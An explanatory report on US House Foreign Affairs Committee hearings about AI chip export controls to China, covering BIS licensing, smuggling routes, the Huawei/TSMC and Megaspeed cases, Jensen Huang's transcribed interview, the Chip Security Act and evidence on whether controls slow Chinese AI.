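# House Foreign Affairs Committee hearings on AI chips, export controls and competition with China

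## What are these hearings, and what power does the committee have over chip exports?

The US House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees foreign policy, including export controls, which are the federal rules on what goods and technologies companies may send abroad, to whom and for what use. Since October 2022, these rules have restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips, chiefly Nvidia's, and of chipmaking machines. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, decides on licenses and enforces both.

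Since 2025 the committee has questioned the officials who run BIS, former national security officials and outside experts about these controls. In December 2026 it also questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, chairs the committee. Gregory Meeks of New York leads its Democrats as ranking member, the title for the senior member of the minority party. The South and Central Asia Subcommittee has handled much of the work on chips. Bill Huizenga of Michigan chairs it, and Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California is its ranking member.

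### Why a foreign affairs committee oversees chips

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of its power over exports to the president. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the modern system to 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. A 1949 law listed national security, foreign policy and protection of the domestic economy as reasons for controls, and those reasons have lasted. The current law is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its predecessor last expired in 2001, and presidents then used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. The 2018 act has no expiry date, so the committee cannot use a renewal deadline as leverage over the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

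The act covers AI chips as "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military applications. *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) gives the full committee responsibility for dual-use licensing policy and the Commerce Department's work under the 2018 act. The South and Central Asia Subcommittee's listed duties cover its region, public diplomacy and the Peace Corps, but the chairman of the full committee may give a regional subcommittee other matters. That is presumably how Huizenga's subcommittee came to question the head of BIS about Nvidia.

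In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles dual-use controls, and the Foreign Relations Committee also takes testimony on AI competition with China, so Congress has heard much of its testimony about chips outside the House committee.

### How a license application moves

A company that wants to ship a chip abroad first has to work out whether it needs a license. BIS's Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number and a reason for control. Whether a license is required depends on that number, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Even an item that is not on the list may need a license if it is going to a military user. An export license allows the company to ship a controlled item to a named buyer, but the company may ship less than BIS approved, or nothing.

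Fergusson and colleagues set out the path of an application as it stood in 2021:

1. Within nine days BIS must ask the company for more information, refer the application to other departments, approve it, give notice of a denial, or return it because the item needs no license.
2. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial and must give a legal ground for a denial. If it misses the deadline, the rules treat it as having no objection. Some actions, such as a request for more information, can stop the clock.
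3. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that loses has five days to appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, which votes within 11 days.
4. The next appeal goes to a board of the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, which decides by majority vote. A member of that board may then appeal to the president.

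The departments have 90 days for all of this. The president has no deadline.

Congress has no role in this sequence. For arms exports, by contrast, the law requires the executive branch to notify Congress of larger sales in advance. The sequence also does not explain how some of the biggest chip decisions were made. On paper, the president steps in only when departments cannot settle a dispute. But President Trump himself announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China if the United States received 25%, as MeriTalk reported in *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*.

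### The Entity List and the Foreign Direct Product Rule

Two instruments come up in almost every hearing. One is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to send them specified US technology. BIS can still approve sales to listed firms, and the terms differ from firm to firm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), licensing guidance for the Chinese telecoms and chip company Huawei restricted 5G technology but not 4G. The list covers only the companies and subsidiaries that BIS names. After Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list Honor, which went back to licensing US technology.

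Most advanced chips are made outside the United States, but the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to some foreign-made goods if their makers used US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS widened the rule to cover any firm that used such tools to produce chips for Huawei. A Taiwanese manufacturer could then need US permission to deliver a chip made in Taiwan to a Chinese customer. BIS applied the rule to advanced computing chips in 2022 and to more chipmaking tools in 2024.

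### The chip rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The main steps up to September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service dates them, and two later ones were these:

- **October 2022:** BIS required licenses for advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for related chipmaking tools. Nvidia then designed slower versions for China, the A800 and H800.
- **October 2023:** BIS extended the controls to chips just below the 2022 limits, among them the A800 and H800. Nvidia followed with the H20.
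- **December 2024:** BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and on more tools. It put 140 Chinese and China-linked organizations on the Entity List.
- **January 2025:** In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three groups. The Trump administration rescinded it in May.
- **March to May 2025:** BIS listed 42 more Chinese organizations, told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license for China, and warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate US controls.
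- **August 2025:** BIS approved sales to China of the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- **September 2025:** BIS listed 23 more Chinese organizations. It also withdrew the standing permission under which Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, had supplied their plants in China, with effect from the end of the year.
- **January 2026:** BIS issued a rule on licensing H200-class chips for China. Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public meetings, gives January 13 as the release date.
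- **November 16, 2026:** The Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced US chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That body is a separate House committee on competition with China, under John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican.

### How a hearing works

House rules and the Foreign Affairs Committee's own rules govern its hearings. The committee must normally announce a hearing a week ahead and hold it in public unless members vote to close it. Both parties call witnesses. Each witness files a written statement at least two business days in advance and gives only a short summary aloud. Witnesses from outside government must also disclose federal grants and foreign government payments related to the hearing's subject, and any position as a director, officer or adviser of an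 organization with an interest in it.

Each member then has five minutes, including the witness's answers, so a member who talks for four minutes leaves one for the reply. A witness in that position has little time to explain where a striking number came from, and the written statement is usually a better place to look for the source. Members can also send questions after the hearing. The printed record of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023) has a section of answers to such questions at the back.

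It also matters whom a witness speaks for. The head of BIS presents the administration's position. Jon Finer, who was principal deputy national security adviser under President Biden, opened the *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026) by saying he was appearing in a personal capacity.

At a markup, members debate a bill, amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full House. A majority of the committee must be present for that last vote. Unlike a hearing, a markup has no witness testimony.

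A transcribed interview is closed questioning that a reporter transcribes word for word. In *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (November 2026), the committee announced that Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had volunteered for such interviews. Huang was interviewed under oath on December 1 before the chairmen and ranking members of both the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP, according to the Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter was interviewed the next day.

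A transcribed interview allows far longer questioning than five-minute turns do. A passage highlighted in *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) is on page 238 of the transcript. But the committee chooses what the public learns first. It published its *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) on the evening of the interview, three days before readers could check it against a transcript. Huang's public testimony that week was to a Senate committee, as ABC News noted in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026).

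### The main hearings and witnesses

| Date | Title or subject | Level | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget: Export Controls and the AI Arms Race | Subcommittee | Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS |
| November 20, 2025 | Export Control Loopholes: Chipmaking Tools and Their Subcomponents | Subcommittee | Dean Ball, Foundation for American Innovation; Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations; Kevin Wolf, Akin (law firm) |
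| January 14, 2026 | Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party | Full committee | Matt Pottinger, former deputy national security adviser; Oren Cass, American Compass; Jon Finer |
| February 24, 2026 | Strengthening Export Control Enforcement | Subcommittee | David Peters, head of export enforcement at BIS |
| July 14, 2026 | Questioning of the head of BIS | Full committee | Jeffrey Kessler |

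The committee held hearings on many of the same issues under its previous chairman, Michael McCaul of Texas. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, testified to the full committee in February 2023. He returned in March 2024 with Jose Fernandez, a State Department official, for a hearing announced in *Chairman McCaul Announces Hearing on Countering China* (2024). Between those hearings, the oversight subcommittee held a two-part review of BIS. In May 2023 it heard four outside experts, whom the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats list as Nazak Nikakhtar, Steve Coonen, Giovanna Cinelli and Kevin Wolf. In December it heard two serving BIS officials, Matthew Axelrod and Thea Kendler. Wolf, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, has testified in both periods.

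None of the witnesses in the table represented the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security or the Institute for Progress, although all three think tanks are prominent in the chip debate. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) is testimony that Gregory Allen of CSIS gave to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on December 2, 2025. Feith (2026) included Huawei production estimates from the Institute for Progress in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

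### What the committee can and cannot do

The committee can call officials to testify on the record and can ask for documents. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the chairman or the ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction may request licensing information from the executive branch, including the applications themselves, so the minority party has this power too. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee, used a similar statutory power to demand information on chip controls, as she announced in *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). If a request fails, the House committee can vote to issue a subpoena.

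Publishing the material is harder because companies submit license applications in confidence, and the act bars members from disclosing confidential information unless the full committee finds that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. In February 2023, the committee did release totals for licenses to companies on the Entity List. A newer law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on its licensing and its checks of foreign buyers.

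The committee changes policy through legislation. In July 2024 it approved several export-control measures, including a resolution to block a BIS rule on firearms exports. Export Compliance Daily expected the resolution to struggle in the Senate, according to *House Panel Advances Bills on Gun Export Controls, Entity List* (2024). On April 22, 2026, the committee approved another group of bills, covering matters such as BIS's computer systems and the number of export control officers abroad, according to Govly's *Markup on Various Measures* (2026). After committee approval, a bill still has to pass the House and the Senate, and then the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. When Mast and Moolenaar released the Huang transcript in December 2026, they were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

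The committee cannot issue, refuse or revoke an export license. Those decisions stay with BIS, the reviewing departments and the president, regardless of how a hearing goes. The committee also does not set BIS's budget. Huizenga's subcommittee spent its June 2025 hearing on the agency's funding request, but the House and Senate appropriations committees write the bills that fund the agency.

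## How do restricted chips reach China, and can the US stop them?

BIS can grant or refuse a license only when a company applies for one, but much of the committee's questioning has concerned chips that reach Chinese buyers without a license and chips that Chinese firms use in other countries. Estimates of the smuggling trade are rough because smugglers don't report their shipments. *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), from the February enforcement hearing, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. The night before the hearing, Reuters had reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200.

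### Four routes around the controls

Most people use "smuggling" to mean resale, in which a company in a third country orders servers containing the chips and passes them on to a buyer in China. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the committee about an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. An indictment is only an accusation, but the alleged sum suggests a wholesale trade rather than individuals carrying small numbers of chips.

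Chinese companies can also buy through subsidiaries abroad. The chips may then sit in a data center in Malaysia or Singapore and never enter China. Whether the purchase needs a license depends on whether the rule is based on the chips' destination or the buyer's parent company.

A Chinese firm can use restricted chips without buying them by renting computing time in a foreign data center. It sends its data there, trains a model on the chips and downloads the result, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

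A restricted company can also obtain chips through contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, which make chips to other firms' designs. It gets another firm to place the order and conceal the real customer. China then obtains chips of its own design, made on better machines than Chinese factories have, rather than Nvidia chips.

### Huawei and TSMC

In February remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huizenga said Huawei had smuggled enough parts out of TSMC in 2024 for 1.5 million of its best AI chips. He called it the worst violation of export controls in American history. He gave no source for the number.

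The components are dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two of them, so 1.5 million chips would take about three million dies. Gregory Allen's think tank, CSIS, reported in March 2025 that, according to government sources, TSMC had made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei, enough for about a million 910Cs. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation told Reuters the next month that the number was close to three million, which would match Huizenga's figure. These estimates support the scale of the claim, but 1.5 million is at the high end. The number of finished chips would also be lower, because some dies fail when Huawei packages them in pairs.

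TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. Its chips are suspected of reaching Huawei after that through an order in another company's name, which is smuggling only in a loose sense. Huizenga said the US government found out only because a "tech blog" discovered the parts and alerted BIS. If so, neither TSMC's checks nor BIS's own investigators caught the largest known case. In February 2026 Huizenga was still waiting to see what penalty TSMC would face.

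### What the penalties count

Kessler told the committee in July 2026 that BIS had imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties in 2026 were already double those of the year before. He also cited $36 million from a case against Bosch over microelectronics and automotive software that reached a company on the Entity List. Five months earlier, in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, the head of BIS enforcement had pointed to a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American toolmaker that had illegally exported chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List, and a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip design software (Peters, 2026).

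Annual totals can depend on one or two large settlements, so the increase looks smaller when measured from 2023 instead of 2024. Peters called the Applied Materials penalty the second-largest "stand-alone" penalty BIS had ever imposed. The largest was the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in April 2023, under President Biden, for selling hard drives to Huawei. Kessler described penalties before the Trump administration as "anemic," which is fair for 2024 but not for 2023.

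None of the three company cases was about AI chips, either. Chipmaking tools and design software matter a great deal to China's chip industry, but a fine on Cadence is not much help in estimating how many Nvidia servers reached China. The AI chip cases were criminal: the server indictment, and the indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida that Peters mentioned.

Penalties have a more basic flaw as a measure of success. A penalty records a violation that investigators found, proved or settled, often long after the goods had left. The total can rise because BIS is catching more offenders, because there are more offenders to catch, or because a company with large sales settled. It also leaves out shipments that smugglers abandoned out of fear. To know whether enforcement is working, the committee would need an estimate of how many chips get through each year, and neither official's written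 statement included one.

Peters gave the committee figures for judging whether fines deter violations. The maximum fine under the Export Control Reform Act is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Applied Materials paid the maximum, which implies shipments worth about $126 million. For arms exports, the maximum is about $1.2 million per violation. Peters asked the committee to consider higher limits and argued that BIS more than pays for itself. He said that in fiscal 2025 it had an enforcement budget of $87 million and brought in $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. These figures do not match Kessler's $324 million, probably because they cover different periods and types of penalty.

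### The budget for investigators

Kessler said BIS's investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration's 2027 budget request would more than double the enforcement unit:

| | 2026 | 2027 request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement funding | $122 million | $301 million | 147% |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 | 124% |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 | 160% |

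The request also included $11.7 million and 38 positions for engineers and technical experts. Enforcement cases depend on their judgment of whether a seized or suspect item needed a license.

For 2026, Congress gave the administration much less than it requested. Peters said the administration had asked for a 123% increase in enforcement funding. That would have raised it from $87 million in fiscal 2025 to about $194 million. Kessler put the 2026 figure at $122 million, a 40% increase and roughly a third of the extra money requested. For BIS as a whole, Huizenga said, the administration asked for 77% more and the House agreed, but the Senate would accept only 23%. The 2027 request for enforcement is more than 50% larger than the 2026 request.

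Overseas staff matter most for detecting resale, since someone has to visit a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check whether the servers are still there. But the 65 officials would cover every kind of dual-use good around the world, and BIS would have to hire and train 370 new people for the whole unit. Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger," but even the full request would only slightly more than double its size.

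### More enforcement or tighter rules?

Kessler's July statement argued for money and staff but proposed no new chip rules. Several members saw the rules themselves as the problem and complained about loopholes that BIS had left open, including in its May 31, 2026 guidance on Blackwell chips. Young Kim, a California Republican, raised a gap in the controls on contract chipmakers. In December, Meeks was still asking why the administration "did not adopt new rules to curb chip smuggling," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

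The members are more persuasive on remote use and overseas subsidiaries, because even with more staff, investigators cannot bring cases against activity the rules allow. Kessler's argument is stronger on resale, which was already illegal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules on remote access in November. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which suggests the push came from outside Kessler's bureau. Moolenaar welcomed the rule and said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years," according to the Select Committee on the CCP.

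The rule took effect on November 19. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the main changes.

To restrict remote use, the rule now requires a company to get a license before shipping advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centers that operate as one system count together. The requirement also applies if an operator buys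 chips for another purpose and later starts serving Chinese customers with them. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

To limit resale, BIS added license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS also restored earlier license requirements for other groups of countries.

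The rule also requires contract chipmakers to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now given them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is not on its approved or authorized lists. This kind of check might have stopped the Huawei order, although a factory still has to work out who is really behind a design.

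In the same document, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but had left the text in place, and exporters spent 18 months unsure which parts still applied.

These controls are limited because BIS has to prove that an exporter knew about the prohibited use, and smaller rentals fall below the threshold. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of past remote-access arrangements "contestable," so companies may dispute old deals as well as new ones. BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

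### The testimony about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips. Press reports have raised the possibility that some of them went to China, but this remains an allegation. The smuggling controversy around the company goes back years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026).

Members wanted to know whether Jensen Huang's alleged personal relationship with Alice Huang, who once worked at Megaspeed, affected how Nvidia dealt with the company or with the government's investigation of it. According to press reports, she is a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

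In his opening statement at the December 1 interview, Huang denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*. Under questioning, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how it had vetted the company or why it had stopped those sales, according to the Republican majority's summary for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He repeatedly said that Tim Teter was responsible for such matters.

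*Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that the transcript is 253 pages long and covers nearly 12 hours of testimony. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee release, the majority also counted 122 uses of "I don't know." A chief executive might well not know the sales figures for one customer, but it is harder to understand why Huang could not explain why sales ended to a company whose troubles, Teter's testimony the next day indicated, he had discussed in person.

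The two parties described Huang's main concession differently. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Meeks said Huang now agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The majority wrote in its headline that Huang "finally admits" diversion exists, but in the text below it wrote only that he had seen reports of smuggling, did not deny them, and would not say whether he stood by his earlier remark. The transcript release cites pages 14 to 16 for the exchange. Meeks did not mention Megaspeed in his statement. He did report that the White House had given Huang guidance on his testimony, including a reminder to be "thoughtful," which the majority left out of its five takeaways.

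The account of Teter's December 2 interview comes from the Republican majority, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter said he learned by email in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss a Singaporean investigation into her. He understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on. Teter spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and then to Kessler, who referred him to BIS's enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility." His answer is a senior colleague's suspicion and does not establish Jensen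 Huang's motive.

Teter also said he ordered Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations says Nvidia decided in June 2025 to put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell list," while publicly defending the company's dealings as routine. Both dates could be right if the June listing did not stop every sale, which would mean Nvidia had doubts about Megaspeed for months before it fully acted on them. The Council also says Nvidia gave the Commerce Department an incomplete account of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed.

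Since November Nvidia has refused to sell to other companies associated with Alice Huang's network, but Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server manufacturers who distribute its products in Southeast Asia. The companies might therefore still be able to get Nvidia chips by buying servers from those manufacturers.

Nvidia responded publicly the following day. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information and that he had not thought she was a spy. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them, which does not rule out that customers diverted chips without Nvidia believing they would. Huang acknowledged recent reports about possible diversion by Megaspeed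 and promised to cooperate with government inquiries. Nvidia has created the positions of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls.

### Tracking chips after they leave

Teter told the committee that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act that year to make missing chips easier to notice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable," reliable checks on whether somebody has diverted a chip.

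The bill lets the department choose between requiring chips to report their location when they come online and relying on periodic inspections and inventories at the buyer's site, which would give much weaker protection. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, sensibly points out that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can arrange for the right chips to be there. Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which were shorter in the bill's original 2025 version.

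The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said Nvidia's own representatives had privately told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But Foster's account is easier to believe because Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require specialist cloud customers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring software, which can track where chips are.

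Location checks would help most against resale. They would not stop a Chinese customer from using chips that stay in a Malaysian data center, or a contract chipmaker from filling an order for a buyer that hides its identity.

The bill is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott "for the first time signaled his support" for the chip measures, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) goes further, describing his approval as the last one the measures needed after House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, on sales of Blackwell-class chips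 and remote access, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking tools.

The Chip Security Act could still be left out of the final defense bill. A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to keep another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of that year's defense bill. If the Chip Security Act passes this December with its one-year deadline unchanged, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the first tracking requirement.

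## Do the controls slow Chinese frontier AI?

Export controls can hold China back even if they are partly evaded. Witnesses before the committee often treat three separate claims as a single question. The claims are that the controls limit China's compute (the computing power to train and run AI models), that a shortage of compute weakens China's best models, and that the controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. All three could be true at once.

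The committee would need different evidence to judge each claim. For compute, it would need to know how many chips China makes, buys, smuggles and rents, how fast those chips are, and how many its companies would have bought without the controls. For models, it would need to know how far Chinese developers trail American ones and whether they blame a lack of chips. For the chip industry, it would need to compare the progress of Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers with the trend before the controls.

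Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025 that access to advanced chips was the biggest US advantage. She called the controls "a huge success, or at least had the signs of being a huge success," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). Her claim about chips supports her view of the controls only if limited compute is what holds Chinese developers back.

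### Huawei's output and the compute gap

Kessler told Huizenga's subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. He also warned members not to be complacent, because China was spending heavily to make more and better chips.

Other estimates were higher. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Part of the difference between the estimates may come from the TSMC dies, which Huawei could package without making new silicon. Huawei does not publish production totals.

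The number of chips matters less if each one is slow. In *Protecting the Foundation*, the written statement for the November 2025 hearing, McGuire (2025) put China's best AI chip at 20% of the processing power of the best American one. Based on the two companies' published product plans, McGuire expected Huawei's best chip to have 4% of the power of Nvidia's best by the end of 2027.

McGuire has elsewhere put the 2027 gap at seventeen times, probably because he used a different number format. In the plans both companies published in 2025, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra performs 100 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and Huawei's Ascend 960 performs 4 quadrillion, which gives the 4% figure. On 8-bit numbers, which are more precise, the speeds are about 35 quadrillion and 2 quadrillion, or roughly seventeen to one.

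Both ratios compare promised peak speeds and leave out memory, software and the links between chips. Huawei makes up for some of its weakness by wiring hundreds of Ascend chips into one system, which uses a lot of electricity. Rubin Ultra also packs four large dies into one package, so part of the gap comes from Nvidia counting four dies as one chip.

The computing power Huawei can supply depends on both the number and the quality of its chips. If Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2025, each with 20% of the power of the best American chip, together they would equal 40,000 of those American chips. If it makes a million chips in 2027, each with 4% of the power of that year's best American chip, the total will again equal 40,000. Huawei would be making five times as many chips, but their combined power would equal the same number of Nvidia's newest chips as before.

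China would still have at least five times as much new domestic compute as before. It could then train models that it could not have trained in 2025, even if American companies had moved further ahead. Kessler's warning is therefore compatible with the widening gap that McGuire described.

Chinese companies use smuggled and rented chips as well as domestic ones. At the July 2026 hearing, Kessler gave the first official confirmation that Nvidia's H200 had begun shipping to China, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. The evidence that controls have limited China's compute is strong, but estimates based on Huawei's production alone will overstate the shortage.

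### What DeepSeek shows

DeepSeek became the standard test case in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at step-by-step reasoning. The company said the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed.

The H800 is weak evidence for that conclusion, because Nvidia could legally sell it to China until October 2023. DeepSeek showed how much a skilled team could do with chips the rules allowed. Its $5.6 million figure also left out earlier experiments and the cost of buying the hardware. Because DeepSeek published many of its methods, American companies could apply them to far larger stocks of chips.

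DeepSeek's experience suggests the shortage is real. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

Reuters reported in February 2026, on the word of an unnamed US official, that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. If the report is accurate, supporters and critics of the controls can both cite it. DeepSeek probably would not have taken the risk if Huawei's chips had been good enough, so the controls were restricting something it needed, but they did not stop it from getting the chips. How much they slowed DeepSeek depends on how many chips it obtained, how long that took and what it paid. When The Information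 published a similar allegation in December 2025, Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme and called the idea "farfetched," but promised to pursue any tips.

Another dispute concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 OpenAI told the Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek was using distillation to copy the abilities of American models. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in that explanation. During peer review of their paper on R1, which Nature published in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had probably been trained on AI-written text from the web.

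Distillation makes it harder to judge the controls by comparing models. A company that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model can catch up with less compute than the rival needed, but the rival has to build its model first. In that case, a small gap between Chinese and American models would not show that compute is unimportant. The committee has treated copying as a separate problem, and in April 2026 it advanced a bill against foreign adversaries "extracting key technical features" of closed American models, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

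In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best released American models. The full gap is probably larger, because the leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released. A lag of months is still small compared with a fivefold gap in chips. Distillation, published research, and smuggled or rented hardware may all have reduced the lag. Comparing individual models also leaves out the compute needed to serve millions of users or run thousands of AI agents, where a shortage could do more damage. DeepSeek's difficulties are good evidence that compute constrains Chinese developers, but they don't show how many months of the lag are due to the controls.

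### Why older chipmaking machines still matter

How long the shortage lasts depends largely on whether Huawei and its suppliers can obtain the machines needed to make better chips. The South and Central Asia Subcommittee considered this question in November 2025.

The most important machines are for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced type. McGuire said a laser in these machines fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turning them into plasma that gives off the light. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China.

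China can still make AI chips with the previous generation of chipmaking machines, called deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. Manufacturers name chip generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. A factory can make 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, although this takes longer and spoils more chips. Ball (2025) told the subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* that companies like Huawei depend on ASML's DUV immersion machines for every AI chip they make.

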